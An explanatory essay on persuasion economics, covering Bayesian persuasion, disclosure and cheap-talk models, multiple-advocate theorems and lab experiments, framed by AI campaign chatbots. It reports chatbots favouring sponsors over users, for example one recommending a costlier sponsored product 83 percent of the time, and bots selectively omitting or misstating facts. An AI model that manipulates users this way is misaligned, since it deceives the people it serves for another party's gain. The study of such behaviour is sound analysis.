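# Does competition among AI persuaders leave listeners better or worse informed?

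## What does an advocate try to do, and when is a listener better informed?

In economics, to persuade is to give someone information in order to influence a decision they will make. Lawyers in court, advertisers, lobbyists and political campaigns all do this. The advocate (economists say "sender") supplies the information, and the listener ("receiver") hears it and decides. AI systems now act as advocates too, sometimes on opposite sides of the same decision. The question is whether this competition leaves the listener better or worse informed.

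A voter in the American midterm elections of November 2026 could get text messages from a campaign's chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of campaigns using such bots. The campaigns gave the bots approved material, and the bots held thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Deseret News (2026) reported that one supplier trains its models entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks and favorite talking points. Suppose both candidates for a House seat run such a bot, and an undecided voter asks each bot about a planned data center. One bot writes about jobs and tax revenue, the other about electricity bills, and neither mentions what hurts its own candidate. The voter has now heard two selections of the facts instead of the one a single bot would have given.

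Advocates can be hard to spot. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models recommend when the company behind them earns money from advertising. Most of the models put the company's interest above the user's in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, recommended a sponsored product 83 percent of the time when it was almost twice as expensive as the alternative.

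A long tradition in law and politics holds that competition brings out the truth, and this idea underlies press freedom and the adversarial trial. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) cites that tradition but shows that, in general, competition can leave listeners either better or worse informed. The question also matters to some AI safety researchers, who propose to supervise powerful AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge.

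### Beliefs, signals and the Blackwell order

A listener begins with a *prior*, the probability they give to a claim before hearing any evidence. If three in ten used cars of some model have a bad gearbox, a buyer who knows only this has a prior of 30 percent. A *signal* is a rule that links the true state of the world to what the listener sees. A mechanic's inspection that catches 90 percent of bad gearboxes and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones is a signal. The *posterior* is the probability the listener gives to the claim after seeing the result. The buyer's posterior is about 79 percent if the mechanic flags the car and about 5 percent if the car passes.

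The inspection flags 34 of every 100 cars and passes 66. The two posteriors, weighted by those shares, average 30 percent, which is the prior. The average equals the prior for every signal and every listener who reasons correctly. An advocate therefore cannot choose evidence that raises such a listener's belief on average, and can persuade the listener only by choosing how the possible beliefs spread out around the prior.

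By the standard definition, one signal is more informative than another if every rational decision-maker would do at least as well with it in any decision. This definition goes back to the statistician David Blackwell and reached its mature form in his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example in which a claim has a prior of 50 percent and there are two tests of it, one right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Anyone who has the 80 percent test can reproduce the 60 percent test by flipping the result at random one time in three. The 80 percent test can't be recovered from the 60 percent test, because the weaker test contains less information. Blackwell's theorem states that whenever one signal is better for everyone, the worse signal can be produced by randomly scrambling the better one in this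 way.

The order leaves many pairs unranked. One inspection might never miss a bad gearbox but reject some good ones, while another never rejects a good gearbox but misses some bad ones. Neither is more informative than the other, because a buyer who mainly wants to avoid a breakdown wants the first, while a buyer who mainly wants to avoid losing a bargain may want the second.

### Three models of talk, and which of them fits a chatbot

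Economists have three main models of an advocate, and they differ in what the advocate is able to do.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models an advocate who picks a signal before knowing the truth. The listener knows which signal it is, and the advocate cannot alter or hide the result. A drug company that registers a trial before enrolling any patients is in roughly this position.

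In *verifiable disclosure*, the advocate knows the truth and may withhold it, but cannot state anything false. In theory, these rules work against the advocate, because silence hides nothing. If sellers can prove that a gearbox is good, those with good ones will do so, and buyers will assume that a seller who stays silent has a bad one. This argument holds only if buyers are suspicious and know that the seller has the facts, and real people are often not suspicious enough. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, cite experiments in which listeners inferred too little from an advocate's silence.

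In *cheap talk*, an advocate can say anything, true or false, without penalty, and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the advocate can still convey some information if the two parties' interests overlap, but only coarsely. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the advocate wants the listener's estimate to be 0.12 too high. The most informative messages they can sustain are then "low" for anything under 0.26 and "high" for the rest. The listener guesses 0.13 on hearing "low" and 0.63 on hearing "high". An advocate whose true number is exactly 0.26 wants a guess of 0.38, halfway between those two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. With any finer set of messages, the advocate would be tempted to exaggerate, and the listener would stop believing them.

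Fréchette and colleagues put all three models on one scale. Their advocate announces a signal, learns the truth, and then with some probability gets to revise the message in secret. The lower that probability, the more firmly the advocate is committed. Theory predicts that commitment leaves the listener better informed when claims can't be checked, because it restrains lying, and less informed when they can, because it lets the advocate promise in advance to be vague. Laboratory subjects moved in both predicted directions, but the size of the effects did not match the theory. With full commitment, checkability should make no difference, yet subjects revealed more when their claims were checkable, partly because some of them never learned to use their commitment.

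Researchers disagree about whether to model a chatbot as a committed advocate or as a speaker engaged in cheap talk. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, treat it as a committed advocate because a company fixes a model's weights before deploying it, which settles its way of answering before any user arrives. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, choose cheap talk because an AI adviser speaks after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, also call advance commitment unrealistic for dialogue. They instead have the persuader describe the types it might be, honest or dishonest, so that the listener can weigh these possibilities during the conversation.

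Campaign chatbots partly fit each of three models of persuasion. Commitment in the Kamenica and Gentzkow model requires a fixed policy and a listener who knows that policy. A deployed chatbot meets the first condition fairly well, at least until the next update or a new set of instructions from the campaign. It mostly fails the second, because voters don't know how often it leaves out awkward facts. When a chatbot cites a voting record that anyone can look up, verifiable disclosure describes the exchange better. Chatbots can also state falsehoods, which is cheap talk. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, the co-head of one progressive texting firm gave that risk as a reason to avoid them. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary of recent studies, adds that dense factual claims swayed people whether or not the claims were accurate, so listeners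 evidently don't do much of the checking that the disclosure model relies on.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models in a pure cheap-talk game, giving eight models the number game above at several levels of bias. Even when told to maximize their own payoff, the models reported the true number plus their own bias, almost to the decimal, rather than answering vaguely. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, while one who takes the figure at face value is wrong by exactly the bias. The result offers limited reassurance, because the listener in the experiment was a statistical procedure that had already learned to correct for exaggeration, and vagueness would not have raised the models' payoff against it.

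### The prosecutor who convicts 60 percent

The best-known result about a lone advocate comes from an example by Kamenica and Gentzkow. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and so convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the results in full.

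With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, which in a hundred cases means 70 correct verdicts and 30 guilty people who go free. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by ordering a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of a hundred defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge, who knows the test's error rates, works out that a flagged defendant is guilty with probability one half, and convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. The model assumes that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, but if the judge required a 51 percent probability of guilt, the prosecutor would still get about 59 convictions.

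So the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 of those 60 are guilty. No test could produce more convictions. The judge's probabilities of guilt after the test must average 30 percent across all defendants, and the judge convicts only when the probability is at least 50 percent, so the share convicted can be at most 30/50, or 60 percent.

The judge is right in 70 of 100 cases, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. The judge would also get 70 right with no evidence. The advocate changes 60 verdicts from acquittal to conviction, but 30 of those defendants are guilty and 30 are innocent, so the new errors cancel out the corrections.

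A stricter judge gets a more accurate test but, by their own standards, no better a result. If the judge demanded 90 percent certainty, the prosecutor could flag only about three innocent people along with the 30 guilty. But that judge regards one wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as one wrongful acquittal, so the harm (three and a third times nine) again equals 30 wrongful acquittals. The prosecutor always gives just enough information to tip the decision and keeps all the gain from it.

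This test still ranks above no test in the Blackwell order, and it should, because it can help someone whose threshold differs from the judge's. Imagine an official who detains anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of being guilty. Without evidence, this official would detain all hundred defendants. With the prosecutor's test, the official would release 40 innocent people. The test is useless to the judge only because the prosecutor designed it around the judge's threshold.

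Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend the example to an AI system that knows the answers to many yes-or-no questions and wants the user to say "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the user again scores no better than by guessing from the prior. If the answers are correlated, the user can do better, because a message meant to sway the user on one question may reveal something about the answer to another. The score never rises by more than half, and the largest gain they show, with six questions, is about 26 percent.

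These results assume a single advocate with full commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would let that advocate gain more from a rational listener. The outcome could change if a defense lawyer also ran tests.

### Four ways to score the listener

The judge's case also helps distinguish four things that people tend to confuse when they ask whether persuasion "works". The first is the accuracy of beliefs, measured by the average squared gap between the listener's probability of guilt and the truth (1 for guilty, 0 for innocent), where lower is better. The second is the accuracy of decisions. The third is confidence, the probability the listener assigns to having decided correctly. The fourth is welfare, which is what the listener gets from the decision after paying for the persuasion.

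The table shows the first three for the prosecutor's hundred cases. In the third row, the judge trusts the test too much and takes every flag to mean a 95 percent chance of guilt.

| | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Error of beliefs | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, or cheap talk from the prosecutor | 0 | 70 | 0.21 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's test, judge knows its error rates | 60 | 70 | 0.15 | 70% |
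| The same test, judge trusts it too much | 60 | 70 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Verifiable disclosure by a prosecutor who knows the truth | 30 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The judge who understands the test ends up with better beliefs but makes no better decisions. The trusting judge makes the same decisions, but feels nearly certain throughout and has worse beliefs than an ignorant judge would. A prosecutor who noticed this trust could flag all hundred defendants, which would reduce the number of correct verdicts to 30. A listener who misreads a signal can make worse decisions for having heard it, whereas a rational listener who understands it cannot. A voter who does not know what a campaign bot leaves out is closer to the trusting judge.

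A study's findings can depend on how it measures information. Fréchette and colleagues use the correlation between the true state and the listener's action. On that measure, the prosecutor's test scores about 0.53, compared with zero for no evidence. This looks like a solid gain, but the number of correct verdicts is the same in both cases.

Welfare takes into account the time and effort of listening, which the other three leave out. The judge's 70 correct verdicts are worth the same with or without the investigation, so every hour spent hearing it is a loss. Much of the theory leaves this out too. Gentzkow and Kamenica, for example, assume that signals cost nothing to produce and that the listener can absorb all of them without effort. Under those assumptions, the worst an advocate can do is stay silent. But a voter who gets texts from two bots at dinnertime has to spend time and attention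 on them.

Even free and accurate information can leave people worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which an AI assistant correctly shortlists the two best products for each shopper. The shopper then gives too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out, and sellers adjust their prices in response. Some shoppers switch to a cheaper, worse product and lose more in quality than they save, even though their best option is still on the list and costs less than before.

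Blackwell's guarantee also covers only a person who decides alone, with no opponent watching. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI that can privately tell a defender what an attacker would rather keep hidden. The attacker expects this and changes the attack in advance. In such contests, the value of information can be negative. The AI cannot avoid the problem by promising to keep quiet, because the attacker knows that once the AI has the facts, revealing them is better for the defender.

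## When does theory say a rival advocate brings out more truth?

Suppose the defendants in the prosecutor's example have a lawyer who wants an acquittal whether or not the client is guilty. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) analyze this trial in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. As before, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely. If only the lawyer could order tests, the lawyer would order none, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both sides can order tests, the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

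### Why doubt cannot last in the courtroom

The prosecutor's favorite test flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants and clears the other 40. Each flagged defendant is 50 percent likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. If the lawyer orders a further test that proves the guilt of just one of them, that leaves 59 in doubt, of whom 29, or 49 percent, are guilty. The judge then acquits all 59, and convictions fall from 60 to 1.

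The prosecutor can answer with a test that conclusively clears one innocent person among the 59. That leaves 29 guilty people in a group of 58, which is 50 percent again, so the judge convicts them all. The lawyer then proves the guilt of one more. Each reply removes one defendant from the doubtful group, and the two sides keep gaining from their replies until the group is empty.

In the model itself, the two sides choose their tests simultaneously. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its own test alone. In any equilibrium, the judge ends up certain whether each defendant is guilty. If the tests left some defendants with a 20 percent probability of guilt, the judge would acquit them, so the prosecutor would gain from a test that raises two fifths of them to 50 percent, enough to convict, and clears the rest. If some were left at 70 percent, the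 judge would convict them, so the defense lawyer would gain from a test that proves some guilty and brings the rest to just under 50 percent. Full revelation is an equilibrium because once one side has ordered a perfect test, no test the other side orders can change what the judge knows.

The judge now gets 100 verdicts right instead of 70, though neither advocate was aiming for this. The prosecutor would have preferred 60 convictions and the defense lawyer none, and they end up with 30. This holds even if each side sees its test results in private and may hide them, as long as the judge knows which tests each side ordered and neither side can fake a result.

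The result weakens when the advocates share an interest in keeping evidence hidden. In a second version of the trial, the defendant is a terrorist who has confessed, and the only open question is whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. Evidence about this helps terrorist groups train their members, which both attorneys want to avoid. If they care little about that, the judge still learns everything. If they care moderately, an equilibrium may leave the judge believing there is a 25 or 75 percent chance that the confession was legal. The judge is then right in 75 cases out of 100, only five more than with no evidence. If the attorneys care enough, neither reveals anything.

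### Opposed lobbyists with separate researchers

In the argument so far, each side could aim its test at exactly the people the other side's test had left in doubt. Rival lobbyists who commission separate reports usually can't do this. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study advocates whose tests are independent in this way and for whom one side's gain is always the other's loss. They find that listeners still learn the truth in most cases.

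The courtroom example illustrates their reasoning. Either side can secure 30 convictions by ordering a perfect test. The prosecutor will never accept fewer than 30 and the lawyer will never accept more, so every equilibrium has 30. Suppose the lawyer orders an imperfect test, which moves the probability of guilt to either 10 or 80 percent. The prosecutor can order an independent test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and fewer than eight of the innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then almost 80 percent likely to be guilty, and even a favorable result on the lawyer's test can't bring that below 50 percent. The prosecutor gets nearly 38 convictions, so the lawyer's test alone was not an equilibrium. Whatever doubt the lawyer's test leaves, the prosecutor can design a test whose flag outweighs it.

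Under the general theorem, the listener learns the truth in every equilibrium if and only if the advocates' payoffs are "globally nonlinear". This means that, for every pair of possible states of the world, the plot of at least one advocate's payoff bends or jumps as the listener moves from certainty of one state to certainty of the other. If an advocate's plot is a straight line, further evidence about those two states makes no difference to the advocate on average, because the listener's possible updated beliefs average out to the starting belief. If the plot bends or jumps, some further test would raise or lower the advocate's average payoff. The courtroom satisfies the condition because the prosecutor's payoff jumps at 50 percent. If two opposing advocates instead had payoffs strictly proportional to the listener's belief, the condition would fail, and even complete silence would be an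 equilibrium.

The condition is simpler when a single listener chooses among a fixed set of actions. Barring ties, the listener learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if a different action is best in each state. In Ravindran and Cui's example, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports for a politician. The threat from climate change is low, medium or high, and the politician can pass no law, a weak law or a strong one. If each level of threat calls for a different response, the politician learns the level. But a politician who would pass the strong law for either a medium or a high threat may never learn which it is, because neither lobbyist has a reason to distinguish the two when the same law passes either way.

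This always happens when there are more states than actions, since two states must then share a best action. It doesn't harm the politician, who still learns enough to choose correctly, but it could harm someone else who relies on the same reports, such as an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall.

With several listeners, full revelation can even leave most of them worse off. Ravindran and Cui describe three voters choosing between two politicians when the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first voter mildly prefers politician 1 in state 0 and strongly prefers politician 2 in state 1. The second mildly prefers politician 1 in state 1 and strongly prefers politician 2 in state 0. The third always wants politician 1. If nobody knows the state, the first two both vote for politician 2, who wins. If everyone knows it, one of the first two joins the third in voting for politician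 1, who wins in either state. Competition between the politicians forces them to reveal the state, which leaves the first two voters worse off on average.

The theorem also depends on which tests are available. It holds when each lobbyist can choose only how many subjects a scientist tests, as long as there is no upper limit. It fails in a contrived case where each advocate has only two informative tests to choose from. The listener starts at 50 percent, and either advocate alone would move them to about 25 or 75 percent. When the advocates compete, both choose a nearly uninformative test, because even a small shift moves the listener off the exact belief at which the rival profits. The listener ends up between 47 and 53 percent, having learned less than they would have from either advocate alone.

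### Two drug firms that keep quiet

Lawyers on opposite sides investigate the same defendant, but firms often have evidence only about their own products. Firms' interests are also rarely zero-sum, because good news can bring in customers who would otherwise buy nothing. The main counterexample in Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* has both of these features.

Two firms each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working for any given consumer, independently of the other drug. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half are cautious and buy the better-looking drug only if it is more than 50 percent likely to work for them. Each firm either stays silent or discloses which consumers its drug works for. The table shows the share of all consumers who buy from each firm, with firm 1's share first.

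| | Firm 2 stays silent | Firm 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 stays silent** | .25, .25 | .40, .20 |
| **Firm 1 discloses** | .20, .40 | .34, .34 |

If both firms stay silent, the cautious half of consumers buy nothing and the other half split evenly, so each firm gets 25 percent of the market. If only firm 1 discloses, it sells to the 20 percent of consumers for whom its drug works, including cautious ones. The other 80 percent learn that its drug is useless to them, and the half of them who always buy something go to firm 2, which gets 40 percent of the market. If both disclose, they split the consumers who always buy, which gives each firm 25 percent. They also split the 36 percent of cautious consumers for whom at least one drug works, which adds 9 points to each firm's share and brings it to 34 percent.

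A firm sells more by staying silent whatever its rival does: 25 percent rather than 20 if the rival is silent, and 40 rather than 34 if the rival discloses. So both stay silent and consumers learn nothing, although both firms would sell more if both disclosed. If they colluded, they would both disclose fully. Consumers would gain too, because 36 percent of them would end up with a drug that works for them, compared with 10 percent under silence.

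The outcome reverses if each firm can also test the other's drug. If both firms are silent, firm 1 can raise its share from 25 to 40 percent by disclosing whom firm 2's drug works for, and firm 2 has the same incentive. Once both have disclosed this about each other, a firm that stopped would see its share fall from 34 to 20 percent, so neither wants to stop. Full revelation is now an equilibrium, and from any lesser disclosure at least one firm would gain by revealing more about its rival.

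Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe two news organizations covering a breaking story. Each can publish at once from public information or take time to investigate. Investigating tells readers more about the event, but the delay also reveals how good the reporters are, because better ones finish sooner. Three quarters of reporters are weaker, so an outlet that investigates while its rival rushes will probably lose future readers. Unless both outlets care enough about informing the public, at least one rushes, even though together they would do better by investigating. An embargo on early publication removes the penalty for being slow and makes such failures rarer.

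### The theorem on Blackwell-connected settings

The version of the drug market that works differs from the one that fails in that a single firm can supply any information that is still missing. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this condition. They call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if, whatever the others have chosen to reveal, any single advocate can raise the total information to any feasible level that is more informative.

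The condition holds when every advocate can publish any item from a common pool of facts, or when each can run as many independent trials of the same kind as they like. It fails in the first drug market because firm 1 can't reveal anything about firm 2's drug. It also fails if the number of trials is capped, since two firms together could then run more trials than either could alone. Being able to reveal the whole truth is not enough, because each advocate must also be able to add smaller amounts of information to reach any level in between.

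The theorem compares rivalry with the *collusive outcome*, what the advocates would reveal if they chose together to maximize their joint payoff. This outcome is never more informative than an equilibrium, whatever the advocates want, if and only if the setting is Blackwell-connected.

To prove one direction, suppose that the setting is connected and that collusion would reveal more than some equilibrium does. The advocates' joint payoff is higher under collusion, so at least one of them must do better there. Because the setting is connected, that advocate can supply the missing information alone and bring about the collusive outcome. The advocate would gain by doing so, so the original outcome could not have been an equilibrium.

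For the other direction, if a setting is not connected, there is some situation where one advocate would need help to reach a more informative outcome. Suppose this advocate wants that outcome and the others are indifferent. Colluding advocates would choose it. But if they act separately and the others reveal too little, the one who cares can't make up the difference, so the less informative result is an equilibrium.

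If the setting is connected and every advocate has the same set of tests, neither adding an advocate nor making the advocates' interests more opposed can reduce the information in the least informative equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica focus on that equilibrium because, when two advocates can each reveal everything, full revelation is always an equilibrium. This holds even if both would hate it, because neither can take back what the other has disclosed. Its existence is weak evidence that the truth will come out, since both would then prefer an equilibrium with less disclosure. The courtroom result is much stronger because full revelation is the only equilibrium there.

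The theorem has another limit. It rules out an equilibrium that is less informative than the collusive outcome, but the two may not be comparable in the Blackwell order, because each may inform the listener about something different. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* gives a connected example in which this hurts the listener badly. The listener faces two choices, one a hundred times as important as the other. Two advocates with identical interests want the listener to get the important choice right and to take a safe compromise on the minor one. If they colluded, they would reveal the facts about the important choice and keep the listener uncertain about the minor one. But there is also an equilibrium in which both reveal everything about the minor choice and nothing about the important one. The listener then no longer compromises,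 so the advocates have lost what they wanted and gain nothing by revealing more. On the paper's scale, the listener scores 0.51, compared with about 1.01 under collusion.

The theorem assumes that the advocates choose simultaneously. If they speak in turn, silence can persist even in a connected setting. The theorem also assumes that no advocate can drown out another's evidence.

The two campaign chatbots in the House race are close to the setting with a common pool of facts if both can draw on the same public record, including both candidates' votes. But a bot trained only on its own candidate's website and past remarks is like a drug firm that can test only its own drug.

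### Many sellers, each with its own evidence

Even when sellers can disclose only their own quality, having many rivals can give a seller a reason to disclose that it would lack with only one. Suppose all of a firm's rivals disclose everything, and consider the consumers who always buy the drug that looks best. With one rival, the firm gets half of these consumers if it discloses and 80 percent if it stays silent, because a silent firm wins whenever the rival's drug turns out not to work. With 19 rivals, it gets 5 percent if it discloses but only 1.4 percent if it stays silent, because for almost every consumer at least one of the rivals' drugs has proved to work.

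Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders*, study identical sellers who compete for one buyer and commit to their disclosures in advance. They prove that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which each seller discloses more as the number of sellers grows. Disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity, so the number of rivals matters more here than in the courtroom, where two are enough.

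### Advocates who already know the truth

All these advocates choose their tests before knowing the answer, whereas under verifiable disclosure they already know it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that full revelation is then the only equilibrium if, in every state, some advocate wants the listener to know that state. A seller will keep quiet about a bad gearbox, but a competing seller who has seen the inspection report will produce it. Full revelation therefore no longer depends on the buyer being suspicious of silence, which was the weak point of the argument for a single seller. The condition fails for any fact that no advocate wants the listener to know, such as a cost of the data center that would embarrass both candidates.

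In the cheap-talk model of Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two perfectly informed but biased experts, one after the other. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. With opposite biases, the decision-maker still doesn't learn everything, but adding a round of rebuttal can bring out the full truth.

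Krishna and Morgan's experts disagree about a single quantity. If they report at the same time instead, a listener can in principle learn the exact truth by threatening to do something both would dislike whenever their reports differ. This scheme is fragile because experts who make even tiny errors will disagree by accident, and the listener will then punish them for honest reports.

A more robust method is available when the question has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002) proves in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two experts can then typically reveal everything, however large their biases are. Suppose a voter wants to know how many jobs a data center will bring and how much it will add to electricity bills. One expert wants the voter to overestimate the jobs by 500 but has no wish to distort the estimate of the bills. The other is neutral about the jobs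 but wants the voter to overestimate the increase in bills by $10 a month. The voter can learn both by asking the first expert only about the bills and the second only about the jobs. Neither expert then gains by lying, and this would still be true if the first wanted the jobs estimate to be 5,000 too high.

The biases don't have to line up exactly with the two topics. When the experts report simultaneously and their losses grow with the square of the error, the working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that it is sufficient for the experts' ideal points to be linearly independent. In two dimensions, this means that the experts' ideal points don't both lie on a single line through the listener's ideal point. The listener can then ask each expert about the direction in which that expert has no bias.

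Experts with exactly opposed biases lie on one line, so they don't meet this condition. Two candidates who care only about winning the same vote are likely to be in that position, because one wants the jobs overstated and the bills understated, and the other wants the reverse. Direct opposition forced out the truth in the courtroom, but when claims are unverifiable and cover several topics, a listener may do better with experts whose biases are unrelated.

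### When disclosure is expensive

The models so far assume that advocates can disclose evidence at no cost. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosure is costly, the presence of a rival can lead an advocate to disclose less. In their model, advocates may or may not have evidence, can hide it but not falsify it, and earn a payoff that rises in proportion to the listener's belief.

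If Anne starts out thinking a claim is less likely than Bob does, she expects new evidence to bring Bob's belief closer to her own on average, and stronger evidence to bring it closer still. Bob likewise expects evidence to move Anne's belief toward his. The same reasoning applies to an advocate who has fairly good evidence but must pay to disclose it. If the advocate stays silent, the listener becomes more pessimistic than the advocate thinks is warranted. When a second advocate is also going to speak, the first expects the second's evidence to correct some of that pessimism. The first therefore has less reason to pay for disclosure, and discloses less.

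A small example shows how this can leave the listener worse informed. The listener initially thinks a claim is 50 percent likely to be true. Advocate A argues for the claim and has evidence that correctly shows whether it is true 80 percent of the time. Disclosing the evidence is burdensome enough that A does it only if it raises the listener's belief by more than 55 percentage points. When A is the only advocate, disclosing favorable evidence puts the listener's belief at 80 percent, while silence puts it at 20 percent if the listener takes silence as bad news. This 60-point difference is enough for A to disclose favorable evidence, so the listener learns what the evidence shows either way and judges the claim correctly 80 percent of the time.

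Now add advocate B, who argues against the claim, has independent evidence that is right 75 percent of the time, and can disclose it at no cost. B will show any evidence against the claim, so the listener always learns B's result. Suppose A has favorable evidence but stays silent. The listener again takes this as bad news, starts from 20 percent, and moves to 43 or 8 percent depending on B's result. A believes the claim is probably true, so A expects the listener to end up at about 31 percent on average. Disclosing would raise that average to 80, a gain of 49 points, which no longer covers the cost of 55. So A never discloses. Adding B has therefore replaced A's evidence with B's weaker evidence, and the listener is right 75 percent of the time.

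Kartik and colleagues show that, in general, adding an advocate can help or hurt the listener, and that it can hurt even when the two advocates have opposite biases. They mention an example of this harm but don't present it, and they don't estimate how often it occurs. In their model, an added advocate always brings some information of its own, so the listener is worse off only when the existing advocates hold back more information than the new one adds.

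In this model, a rival's effect on what an advocate discloses depends on whether disclosing evidence or hiding it is costly. If neither is costly, each advocate discloses exactly what they would have disclosed alone, and the listener benefits from hearing two. If hiding evidence is costly, a rival makes each advocate disclose more. The paper's example is the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Hiding bad evidence leaves the listener too optimistic, but the advocate expects the rival's evidence to correct part of that, so hiding it is less worth the risk of a fine.

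Rivalry can also motivate advocates to do the work of finding evidence. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), which Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize, models an employer who can't observe how hard an investigator works and can base pay only on the final decision. A single neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision where it would have been with no evidence, and so can't be paid for the extra work. Two advocates with opposed goals each have a reason to look for evidence for their own side. Hiring them either produces more information or costs the employer less than hiring one investigator.

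## Do listeners in the laboratory do better with two advocates than with one?

The theorems describe advocates and listeners who never make mistakes. Economists have had students play the same games for small sums of money, with one advocate in some sessions and two in others. A second advocate clearly helped when nobody could lie and the listener could see how each test worked. When advocates could lie about a single fact, listeners often gained nothing from having a second one, and in one market game they lost money.

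### Two detectors with opposite errors

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, turned the prosecutor's problem into a guessing game. A computer draws a ball from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones. The listener earns money for guessing its color correctly, and the advocate earns money whenever the listener guesses red. The advocate chooses one of three detectors. One is perfect, one gives no report, and one reports every red ball correctly but reports a fifth of the blue balls as red. The listener sees the advocate's choice and the detector's report. In some sessions, a rival who earns money when the listener guesses blue also sees the choice and the report, and then chooses a second detector. The rival's imperfect detector makes the opposite error, reporting a fifth of the red balls as blue.

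At the University of Arizona, 92 students played 30 rounds with one advocate and 105 played with two. Listeners guessed right 86 percent of the time with one advocate and 93 percent with two. Someone who always guessed blue would have been right 70 percent of the time.

In theory, the first advocate should respond to a rival by choosing the perfect detector. A red report from the imperfect detector raises the probability that the ball is red from 30 to 68 percent, but if the rival's imperfect detector then reports blue, the probability falls back to 30 percent and the listener should guess blue. Lone advocates chose the imperfect detector 66 percent of the time, and advocates with a rival still chose it 48 percent of the time. Use of the perfect detector rose only from 25 to 34 percent. Use of the detector that gives no report also rose, from 9 to 17 percent, which Wu and Ye think reflects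 confusion about a more complicated game.

Almost three quarters of the extra information therefore came from the rival's own detector, and about a quarter from changes in what the first advocate did. The split is about even without the players who often chose the useless detector. A listener who reasons correctly is right 86 percent of the time with the first detector alone and 94 percent with both, because the two detectors make mistakes on different balls. A neutral second test would also have added information, so the experiment is better evidence that listeners benefit from hearing more evidence than that rivalry makes each advocate reveal more.

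That discipline was weak because it depended on the rival and the listener playing well. When the first detector reported red, which left the listener in doubt, only 56 percent of rivals gave the best reply, and 14 percent added no evidence. When two imperfect detectors disagreed, 23 percent of listeners guessed red even though it was less likely. First advocates earned about the same from the imperfect detector as from the perfect one, so they had little reason to switch.

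The design also meant that a rival could help the listener less than in the courtroom. Wu and Ye's imperfect detector flags only one in five blue balls, fewer than the prosecutor's preferred test would, so even a lone advocate gave the listener useful information.

### Sellers who can hide a bad number

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2021) studied advocates who could hide a fact but not falsify it. Sheth's 2019 working paper describes 173 subjects, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. Each advocate draws a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent. The listener then guesses the number. The listener earns more for a closer guess, and the advocate earns more for a higher guess. In theory, every advocate with a 2 or higher reveals it, and listeners take silence to mean 1.

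In the competitive sessions, two advocates draw separate numbers, and the listener guesses both and names a favorite. The computer then pays one advocate, choosing the favorite three times out of four, and the other earns nothing. This setup is closer to the market with two drug firms than to the courtroom, because each advocate has evidence only about itself. The table shows how often advocates revealed each number.

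| Advocate's number | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition mainly affected advocates with middling numbers. Listeners nearly always preferred an advocate who revealed a number to one who stayed silent, so an advocate with a 2 or a 3 had more to gain by revealing it when facing a rival.

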